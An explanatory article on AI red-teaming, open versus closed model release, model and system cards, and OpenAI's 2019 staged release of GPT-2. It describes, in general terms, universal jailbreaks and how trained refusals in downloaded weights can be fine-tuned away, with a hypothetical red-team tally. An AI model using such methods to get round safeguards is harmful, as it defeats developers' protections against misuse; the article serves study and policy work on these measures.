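# Red-teaming, open and closed release, and model cards at AI developers

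## Red-teaming, release choices and model cards: what each one is

Red-teaming, release choices and model cards are three measures that AI developers take around the release of a new model. Red-teaming is an organised attempt, by people or programs, to make a model fail or cause harm, so that the developer can find and fix its faults. The release choice is the developer's decision about who may use the model and whether outsiders may download it or only send it requests. A model card is a document that the developer publishes with the model to state its intended uses, test results and limits.

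### Model weights and who controls them

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output fits the examples it learns from. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a large recent model, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its download page. At two bytes per weight, they take up 5.6 terabytes, which is far too much for a home computer but manageable for a company or university with enough AI chips.

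The usual way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes. Developers also fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can undo that training by fine-tuning the model again.

Safeguards are measures that limit misuse: trained refusals, filters that check requests and answers, monitoring of what users do, and bans on accounts that break the rules. Only the refusals are part of the model's weights. The rest depend on separate software and staff, and they work only where the developer, or a partner it trusts, runs the service.

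This is why it matters whose computers the model runs on. When the developer serves the model from its own, every request passes through machines it controls, so it can block requests, limit how many a user sends, check the logs for signs of abuse, and close accounts. It can also patch a fault for all users at once, or withdraw the model. In 2022, Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, within three days after critics pointed to risks such as disinformation. More recently, government directives led the US company Anthropic to pull earlier versions of its most capable models, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*.

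Once outsiders have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats the public download as the most important boundary because after it users can copy, modify and share the model without the developer seeing. The developer can still publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. A hosting site can delete the download page, and Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, think this stops many casual misusers. It does not stop a determined person from finding a copy elsewhere.

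Developers must fix any problems in an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) before releasing it. Moonshot AI says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Some evidence supports this approach. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data protected against later harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though it may also have weakened some useful skills.

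Serving a model does not make it safe. Attackers still get past the safeguards of served models at a high rate, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the developer has to notice a fault before it can repair it. The developer also keeps control only as long as the weights stay private. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

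### The range of release options

A developer can keep a model entirely inside the company, release all its parts, or choose something in between. The usual classification of these options comes from Irene Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of openness. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks are harder to control.

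| Step | What outsiders can do | A current example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Flamingo (Google) |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of it over time, as the developer widens access | Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, before its weights came out |
| Hosted | Type requests into an app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API (a connection for other software) | Build the model into their own products, and sometimes fine-tune it on the developer's computers | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
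| Downloadable | Run and change it on their own computers | Kimi K3.1 Pro since November 2026 |
| Fully open | Also inspect the training data and code, and repeat the training | Olmicro (Ai2) |

Bengio and colleagues give Flamingo and Midjourney as examples in an updated version of the scale. Flamingo dates from 2022, and newer examples of the first step are scarce because outsiders have never heard of the most closed models. In everyday use, "closed model" is broader than Solaiman's first step and covers any model that outsiders can reach only through the developer's or a partner's service, so Midjourney and Claude Fable are closed models too.

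Kimi K3.1 Pro appears twice because a staged release ends at one of the other steps. Moonshot AI announced the model in late October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company put the weights on Hugging Face in early November. Solaiman sees such a gap as time for the developer to watch for abuse and study possible harms. She thought that serious research of this sort takes at least several weeks and sometimes years, so the two-week gap here was short by her standard.

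A developer can also limit access to selected users at almost any step. Solaiman calls this gating; it is also called restricted access. Anthropic currently offers a single model both with and without gating. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), presents the two names as referring to the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos lacks those safeguards, and organisations must apply and pass a verification programme to get it. Anthropic can enforce this restriction because it can revoke access. Gating a download is much less reliable because recipients can send the file to others, though Solaiman still thought it a useful barrier.

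### Open weights and open-source AI

Most downloadable models are not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, though news stories often call any downloadable model "open source". The Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has also published one for AI. Under that definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it, without asking permission. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share some of the data, a full description of that data is enough.

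Very few well-known models pass. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a check of sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the required information about data. Licences are another obstacle. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists custom terms that open-source licences do not allow, such as bans on certain uses. Another such term requires companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Many of these terms have never been tested in court.

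Olmicro, a set of five small language models from the American research institute Ai2, is an example of the stricter standard. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* offers the weights, training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 snapshots of the models at different points in training. Researchers can use the snapshots to see when a skill first appeared. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

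Researchers can still disagree about how open a release is. Solaiman counted BLOOM, a language model built by more than a thousand researchers, as fully open. Bengio and colleagues put it one step lower because its licence forbids certain uses. The distinction matters less for misuse, because someone who wants to strip out a model's refusals needs the weights and some examples for fine-tuning, but not the original training data. The extra parts of an open-source release mainly help people who want to understand the model or build a new one.

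### Red-teaming and other kinds of test

The name red-teaming comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. AI developers also run other kinds of tests before a release, and the terms for them overlap. The differences are easier to see when each test is applied to the same worry, that a model could help people break into computers.

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks, such as a hundred security puzzles, and counts how many it solves, so scores can be compared across models. Red team members work without a fixed list, asking for help that the model should refuse and changing their approach based on its answers. An input that gets round the safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across many different requests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws this contrast between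 fixed and adaptive testing. Because red-teaming is adaptive, its results depend on who took part, how skilled they were and how long they had, and a report that the team found nothing means little without those details.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. That question distinguishes it from other tests, and several methods can help answer it, including the security puzzles and uplift trials. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with ordinary tools such as web search. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of what the model adds. Red-teaming can also contribute to such an evaluation, but it more often comes later. According to Bengio and colleagues, the safety policies published by large developers commonly have the developer test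 the model's capabilities, add safeguards, and then use red-teaming to help judge how much risk remains.

In practice, people do not keep to these definitions. Developers now use programs to generate attacks in bulk, and a program that sends the same ten thousand attacks to every model is hard to tell from a benchmark. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) also raises this difficulty. There is no agreement on what a red-teaming exercise must include or how to grade it. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), some researchers worry that red-teaming can become a performance.

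*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-teaming for usually stopping as soon as the model produces something harmful, without testing whether a person could have used the answer or found the same information through a search engine. An uplift trial tests both, but it requires recruiting people and giving them time to do the task.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. Arithmetic supports him where the harm is rare. If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that failed on roughly 0.3 per cent of requests would pass a thousand tests only about one time in twenty, so a thousand clean tests make a failure rate above that unlikely. Ruling out a failure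 rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million clean tests.

Krueger's statement looks too strong for common harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out a limit on how far a test result can shift a reasonable person's belief, and found that a modest-sized benchmark can give good evidence of safety for frequent kinds of failure. Kaur then checked eight sets of tests against this limit and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The same limit applies to red-teaming, where the strength of the evidence depends on how differently a safe model and an unsafe one would respond to the attacks.

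### How the three measures depend on each other

Developers publish test results mainly in the documents that come with a model. A model card describes the model. A system card is longer, covers the model and its safeguards, and usually reports the red-teaming and the reasons for the release decision. Developers and researchers sometimes use the two names interchangeably.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a model that is very good at finding faults in software. A capability evaluation confirms this when the model solves 60 of 100 security puzzles. A red team then makes 200 attempts to get the model's help with a break-in. Of these, 5 succeed with every safeguard running, compared with 90 when the filters are off and only the model's trained refusals remain.

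The release choice determines which of these numbers matters. If the developer serves the model itself, the relevant figure is 5, and it may decide that this is tolerable as long as staff watch the logs. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model without the developer's filters, so the relevant figure is at least 90. All 200 attempts could succeed if a user fine-tuned the refusals away. A developer considering open weights should therefore do this fine-tuning itself and test the result before it decides.

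If the developer chooses to serve the model, the system card should give both figures and explain the decision. A card with only the first figure would be accurate for the service but would badly mislead anyone who later obtained the weights.

Two months after the release, an outside researcher reports a universal jailbreak that the red team missed. The developer changes its filter the same afternoon, searches the logs for other people who used the jailbreak, closes their accounts and adds the incident to the model card. If it had released the weights instead, it could have corrected the card just as quickly and uploaded a better version of the model, but everyone who had downloaded the first version would still have it.

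## Model cards: the 2019 proposal and how developers used it

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, researchers at Google, first proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They suggested that anyone who releases a trained model should publish one or two pages with it, explaining what the model is for and how well it works for different people.

Organisations were already using machine learning models in health care, hiring and policing, but developers had no standard way to describe the models' performance. Faults tended to emerge only after they had affected people. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made errors disproportionately often on darker-skinned women. The products' documentation, if any, would not have warned buyers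 about these errors.

Mitchell and colleagues pointed to older industries that had faced similar problems. Electronics makers publish datasheets that show how a component performs under different test conditions. Car safety testers started using dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Model cards were meant to bring this kind of reporting to AI. Their intended readers included developers choosing a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model whose use they had never agreed to, who might use the card to seek redress.

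### The nine parts of a card

The paper lists nine parts for a model card and includes two samples. One describes a small model that detects whether a person in a photo is smiling.

| Part | What the developer should state | On the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, and where to send questions | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
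| Intended use | Purposes and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles on photos, descriptions for blind people; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could change the results, and which of these the developer tested | Age and gender tested; skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
| Metrics | The measures of error, the reasons for choosing them, and their uncertainty | Four error rates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals |
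| Evaluation data | The test set and why the developer chose it | Part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise at least how the data divide among groups | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Charts of the error rates by age and gender |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, and steps taken against them | The photos show public figures |
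| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and advice for users | No results by skin type; gender recorded only as male or not male |

A model's intended use should guide most of the other choices. In the paper's example of a surveillance camera, the operators mainly want to avoid missing anyone they are looking for, while the people being filmed mainly want to avoid being picked out by mistake. A developer could favour either side by choosing which error rate to report. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommended listing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer had prioritised.

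The 2019 proposal let developers adapt the list of parts in a model card to their model, and did not require them to reveal trade secrets. If the training data were confidential, developers could give only basic facts about the groups in the data.

### Disaggregated evaluation

The paper's central idea is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results separately for each group instead of only as an average. Suppose a filter for abusive comments misclassifies 40 per cent of the comments that mention one small religion and 5 per cent of all others. If comments that mention the religion make up 2 per cent of the test set, the overall error rate is 0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 5, or 5.7 per cent. Someone who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect the much higher error rate for those comments.

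Results broken down by one characteristic at a time can miss problems that affect people with a combination of characteristics. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Black women accused General Motors of discriminating against them in hiring. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men, so Black women had no chance at either job. Mitchell and colleagues therefore call for "intersectional" results, which cover combinations such as age and gender, as well as results for each characteristic alone.

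Over the whole test set, all four of the smile detector's error rates were between 4 and 14 per cent. The detector missed real smiles more often than average among men, and many of the older men it labelled as smiling were not smiling. The researchers concluded that the model might suit an app that picks out fun moments from a photo collection, but perhaps not an app for a diverse group of users.

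The paper's other sample card covers TOXICITY, a classifier that Jigsaw, a Google unit, built to help websites moderate comments. It scores each comment by how likely readers are to find it rude or disrespectful enough to leave the discussion. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the first version did well on its test data, but users later discovered that it gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned certain identities. In a presentation, Jigsaw gave the example of a sentence announcing the start of a gay and lesbian film festival, which received a toxicity score of 0.82. Words like "gay" had appeared so often in abusive training comments that the model treated them as a sign of abuse.

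Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, measured the extent of this bias. They used 77,000 artificial sentences, half toxic and half harmless, containing 50 identity terms. Their basic measure is how often a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier would reach 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

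When the harmless and the toxic comment both contained the word "gay", the first version scored 0.98. The score fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared harmless comments containing the word with toxic comments from the rest of the test set. For "homosexual" it was 0.43, which is worse than chance. Websites usually apply one cut-off to all comments, so any cut-off low enough to catch most abuse would also have caught many harmless remarks about gay people. After Jigsaw added more harmless examples to the training data, the sixth version scored 0.84 for "gay" and 0.91 for "homosexual".

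Mitchell and colleagues thought that developers who routinely made model cards might catch such problems earlier. That seems right for problems developers know to look for. Jigsaw's first evaluation did not reveal the problem, and to catch it with a card, Jigsaw would have had to think of identity terms as a factor before testing.

### How the practice spread and thinned

Some early cards followed the proposal closely. Google's *Face Detection* card, for a model that finds faces in images, includes results by face size, angle, and perceived skin tone, gender and age. The share of faces the model found differed by less than 3 percentage points between demographic groups. Readers could download the underlying results and try the model on their own photos.

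Model cards became common mainly through Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, which provided guidance on writing them. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that the site also displayed each model's README, the introductory text programmers customarily include with their files, under the label "Model Card". As a result, a great many models had something called a model card, whether or not it resembled the two examples in the 2019 paper.

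*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the contents of model cards on Hugging Face. The researchers collected all 74,970 model repositories on the site as of October 2022 and found cards in 32,111 of them, or 43 per cent. Those models accounted for about 90 per cent of downloads. The researchers used a keyword search to identify which sections each card contained.

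| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to explain how they had trained a model than how well it worked or where it failed. The average card had only 191 words. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for the whole test set, so they largely omitted the central idea of the original proposal. Over time, training sections were becoming more common, while sections on limitations and evaluation were becoming rarer. Environmental sections were increasing slightly, but software had produced 85 per cent of them from a template.

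These figures are four years old and include many models that hobbyists uploaded for their own use. A missing section matters less for those models than for one with millions of users, but more than half of the 100 most downloaded models had cards with no evaluation section.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards increased downloads. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. In a batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 per cent, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In a second batch of 26, downloads rose by about 2 per cent, the same as in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving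 holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. The uneven results make it hard to say that cards increase downloads, and the experiment did not examine whether people who read the cards used the models more sensibly.

A more recent study found fuller cards, though with a similar imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated how well 100 cards from Hugging Face covered eleven topics. More than 90 per cent included the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65 per cent had something on safety evaluation, and about 60 per cent covered bias or uses to avoid. Only about 20 per cent discussed interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model produces its output.

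The paper describes safety topics as often falling below 50 per cent, but its figures put only interpretability clearly below that level. Many cards mentioned safety without giving details, which was the larger problem. The sample is much smaller than Liang and colleagues' and the two studies counted sections differently, so the higher figures do not establish that cards have improved.

Model cards are difficult to compare because their section names vary. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the 100 cards they studied, including 97 for information about how to use a model.

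Large companies' cards have not always become more informative either. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compared several in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Meta's card for its first LLaMA model gave the percentage of training data from each source, such as 4.5 per cent from the code-sharing site GitHub. For Llama 2, the company described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Google, OpenAI and Meta all cited Mitchell and colleagues, but NTIA found that the contents of their documents varied widely. Readers often could not tell whether a developer had deliberately left something out or did not know it.

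### General-purpose models and system cards

Model cards suit narrow models better than general-purpose ones. The smile detector in the 2019 proposal has one task and two possible answers. A person can check each answer against the photo, and a few error rates then cover most of what a user needs to know.

A chatbot can write computer code, summarise a contract or discuss a medical symptom. Its developer cannot list every intended use in advance, let alone test each one for every group of people. Many of its answers are also not simply right or wrong. An error rate for medical questions in English is weak evidence of how the same model handles legal questions in Swahili or responds to a user seeking help with a crime.

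The other difficulty is that a model is often only one part of a product. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper by Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta, makes this argument, mainly about content-ranking systems. Such a system may combine several models with ordinary software and human reviewers, and one model may use another's output, so separate cards for the models would not explain how the whole system works. In a post that NTIA quotes, Meta gave the example of an image classifier, which it can use to flag harmful pictures or to recommend posts. A mistake has different consequences in each case.

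Procope and colleagues proposed a system card to fill this gap. It would start with a diagram of the system, link to a model card for each model, and follow an example input through every step. Meta (2023) later published 22 system cards explaining how AI selects content on Facebook and Instagram.

OpenAI made a related argument to NTIA that documents about chatbots and similar products should usually describe the effects of the whole system, because those effects depend on how people use it and on protections such as access limits and monitoring for abuse. This argument applies better to models that developers serve themselves than to open-weight models, which others can run without those protections.

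AI developers now publish "system cards" that are rather different from what Meta first proposed under that name. OpenAI published an early example for GPT-4 in 2023. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes more recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, which report safety tests before release, red-teaming and evaluations by outside groups. Microsoft publishes comparable information as "Transparency Notes", while Google mostly uses the name "model card".

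These documents show how far attention has moved from fairness since 2019. Mitchell and colleagues were mainly concerned with whether a model worked equally well for different groups. In the scoring scheme that Mamirov and colleagues designed for current models, tests for fairness and bias are worth 3 points out of 100. Information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is worth 5 points, and information on cyber risk is worth another 5. Red-teaming results are worth only 1 point.

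Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to score public documentation for 50 AI models under this scheme. Documentation was weakest on deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available points. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored highest, at around 80 per cent. The scores measure how much detail a web search could find, not whether it was accurate or published on time. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 in 2025 before publishing its model card.

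Developers retrain and replace the parts of a system, so Procope and colleagues warned that keeping documentation of the whole system current would take a lot of manual work. They also worried that details about how a system works could help attackers, and suggested giving different readers different amounts of information. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want developers to keep a running record of known hazards and fixes in their cards, with a standard identifier for each, as software makers already do for security flaws.

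Longer documents may also lose some of the readers Mitchell and colleagues wrote for. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley told NTIA that long model cards and system cards were important but were not serving users or the people affected by AI.

### Who checks a model card

Developers normally write the cards for their own models and have an interest in making those models look good. Liang and colleagues note that model cards, unlike scientific papers, do not go through peer review. The research institute Data & Society told NTIA that documentation practices would remain voluntary and scattered unless regulation made them binding.

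Mitchell and colleagues had conceded much of this in the original paper, writing that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its creator. They also thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading accounts of a model's results, whether intentional or not. They therefore presented the card as one tool among several, alongside outside audits, adversarial testing and better ways for users to report problems.

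The criticism is therefore strongest against companies or regulators that treat a published card as sufficient evidence of safety. Cards can still be useful, because a specific test result gives outsiders something to check, unlike a general assurance.

Honest authors can also mislead readers, as both of the paper's examples show. The smile detector's card had no results by skin type because the photo collection did not include that information, although Buolamwini's findings on skin type had helped motivate the proposal. The card noted the gap, but readers still could not learn from it whether the detector worked equally well on darker skin.

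"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gave the toxicity classifier's results in pinned AUC, a measure that combines comments about one group with a background set of comments about other groups. Some of the classifier's developers soon found that this measure could give distorted results when the share of toxic comments differed between groups. The card also included a warning that its artificial test sentences covered only a small range of comments. When Borkan and colleagues tested the classifier on real comments, they found more bias than the artificial sentences had revealed. Jigsaw's fix had helped with short comments but made much less difference when the researchers included longer ones.

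Lucy Vasserman, who worked on the classifier, was an author of both papers. Here the people who wrote the card also did the follow-up research and published the less flattering results. With most cards, readers have to hope that somebody else will do that research. Outsiders have since begun to grade what companies disclose, notably in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and some governments now require developers to publish documentation.

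## GPT-2 in 2019: releasing a model in stages

On 14 February 2019, the San Francisco lab OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text by predicting one word after another. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. AI researchers at the time usually put a new model online with its paper. OpenAI instead published the paper with a much smaller version of the model, at first withheld the full version, and released larger versions in three steps over the next nine months.

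### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and said it would not release the full model's weights, the training code or the dataset. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. The model was impressive for its time but unreliable. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

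OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model. When the full model came out, The Next Web ran the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), although OpenAI's announcement had never called the model too dangerous to release.

Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, gives the fullest account of the decision, drawing on 42 interviews with people in AI research. A senior OpenAI employee recalled generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and posting the results for colleagues, who were alarmed at how few tries it took. In January 2019, OpenAI staff read a blog post in which Google researchers listed writing realistic long articles as an exciting use of a similar model. OpenAI staff expected Google to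 release its work in the normal way and wanted to raise the risks first.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Fear of misuse; a promise to discuss the decision again in six months |
| May | 355 million | More risk than the first version, but much less than the full model; many others could already train a similar one |
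| 20 August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; readers found its text almost as credible as real news |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more credible than the August version's; no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million, and older articles use those figures.

### How staged release is meant to work

In February, it looked as though OpenAI might never publish the full model. In May, OpenAI introduced the term "staged release". Each version was supposed to give outsiders time to study the model, build tools to detect its text and discuss the consequences. OpenAI would watch how people used that version and use what it learned to decide on the next. A developer can also stage a release by date, as with GLM-5.3, whose weights came out after a two-week delay in 2026.

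Shevlane sees the staged release as an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma, named after a technology scholar who observed that society tends to learn what a technology does only after it has spread too far to control. OpenAI could not take back published weights, but a mistake with a weaker version would presumably do less harm.

OpenAI also gave four outside research groups access to versions the public did not yet have. The groups' contracts limited them to an agreed project and forbade them to share the model. Everyone else could download text samples from all four model sizes, about 250,000 for each version and setting, so they could start work on detectors without the weights.

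Staged release works only if nobody else releases an equivalent model before the schedule ends. Otherwise the developer is only delaying its own copy. The developer must also be able to detect misuse and be prepared to stop if it finds any. OpenAI accepted this in August, when it wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to release the full model. The smaller versions must also be a fair guide to the larger ones. A harmful skill might appear only at full size, which is one reason to let partners test the full model early.

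### Other researchers build the same model

On 20 August, OpenAI reported that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later, two graduate students at Brown University released one.

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted another team's published code and collected their own web pages, following the short description in OpenAI's paper. Their model did about as well as the original on most of the standard tests. They estimated that training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied free. Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient team could have done it for less than $10,000. He also thought that Google had a commercial motive, since papers about large models trained on its chips were good advertising for the chips.

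In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Users could tell it what kind of text to write, such as posts in the style of a conspiracy forum. Some critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to propagandists. CTRL weakened both that argument and the case for OpenAI's release schedule.

Other groups did limit their releases. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a small version of its model, though it thought OpenAI overstated the risk of fake news. The chip maker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and released the code but not the weights. A team from the University of Washington and Ai2 built Grover, a model that writes fake news for researchers to study. The team didn't release the largest version publicly until September, but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after looking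 up their names.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded something similar to the full model. The delay was short, and its value depends on what people learned in the meantime.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

Solaiman and colleagues reported on the research in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* in August 2019 and updated the report in November. Irene Solaiman, who later devised the scale of release options, worked at OpenAI at the time.

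Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged its news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a disinformation operation might, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version in the same post.

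A later Cornell survey compared the versions' credibility on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The larger increase, 0.65 points, came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already released in August. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. This makes sense if releasing the 774-million version was safe, but the survey could not establish that.

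OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text. The company did not think this was good enough to use alone, and had suggested in August that a working system might need 99.9 per cent accuracy or better. If a website has a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. More than four in five of the flagged posts will therefore be human-written, compared with about one in eleven at 99.9 per cent accuracy.

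Detectors also did worse on text from fine-tuned models. The Middlebury Institute, another partner, fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. Its researchers found that automatic detectors performed poorly on this text, though their results could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI also looked for gender, racial and religious bias in GPT-2 and put the results in a model card that followed Mitchell and colleagues' proposal, then less than a year old. OpenAI described these checks as incomplete.

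OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code written for either and no actual cases. This could mean that the model was harmless, as some critics had thought all along, that the delay had discouraged misuse, or that misuse had happened and OpenAI had missed it. The company could not watch what people did with downloaded copies, and its detector was too weak to be used to search the internet for GPT-2's text.

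The eleven weeks between the Brown students' release and OpenAI's are slightly more informative. Anyone could get an equivalent model during that time, and no wave of abuse came to light. This slightly supports the critics, though eleven weeks is not long for a propagandist to adopt a new tool.

It is also doubtful that bad news could have stopped the November release, since withholding the model by then would have kept very little from anyone. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision. That was consistent with the policy, because OpenAI had listed replication by others among its considerations in May. Publicly, the company said it had kept to its plan in order to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

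### Publicity and open research

Many researchers disliked the policy from the start. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summed up the mostly negative reaction among academics who worked on language. They thought that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to get attention. OpenAI had made the reaction worse by briefing journalists before most researchers had heard of the model.

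The critics were right that GPT-2's methods were not new. On one standard test of predicting words in Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48, compared with the previous record of 18.3 (lower is better). One researcher joked on Twitter that the 0.8 difference must be what made it dangerous. But a small improvement in prediction can come with a much more noticeable improvement in writing, and Shevlane thinks the quality of GPT-2's long passages was new. He also points out that a lab can hardly warn people about a new ability without appearing to boast about it. People were therefore likely to suspect OpenAI's motives even if the warning was sincere.

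There was evidence for the objection about open research. The Gradient published *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, argued that defenders needed to study large models before attackers built their own. His team had adapted Grover to detect articles it had generated. Zellers said that OpenAI had offered his group only a demo of a smaller GPT-2, with no control over word selection, so they built a model themselves. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access.

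OpenAI's restrictions on researchers helped prompt the replications that undercut its release schedule. Sharing the model with more partners might have reduced the pressure to replicate it, but would also have created more chances for a leak. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that researchers would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering findings.

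Open release also had benefits that a count of misuse leaves out. The Brown students published their collection of web pages as OpenWebText, which people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

### Practising before it mattered

OpenAI's staff defended the release decision on grounds that did not depend on GPT-2 being very dangerous. A senior employee told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic. The employee argued that if labs did not start changing their habits while the precautions still looked like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when the precautions might be very important.

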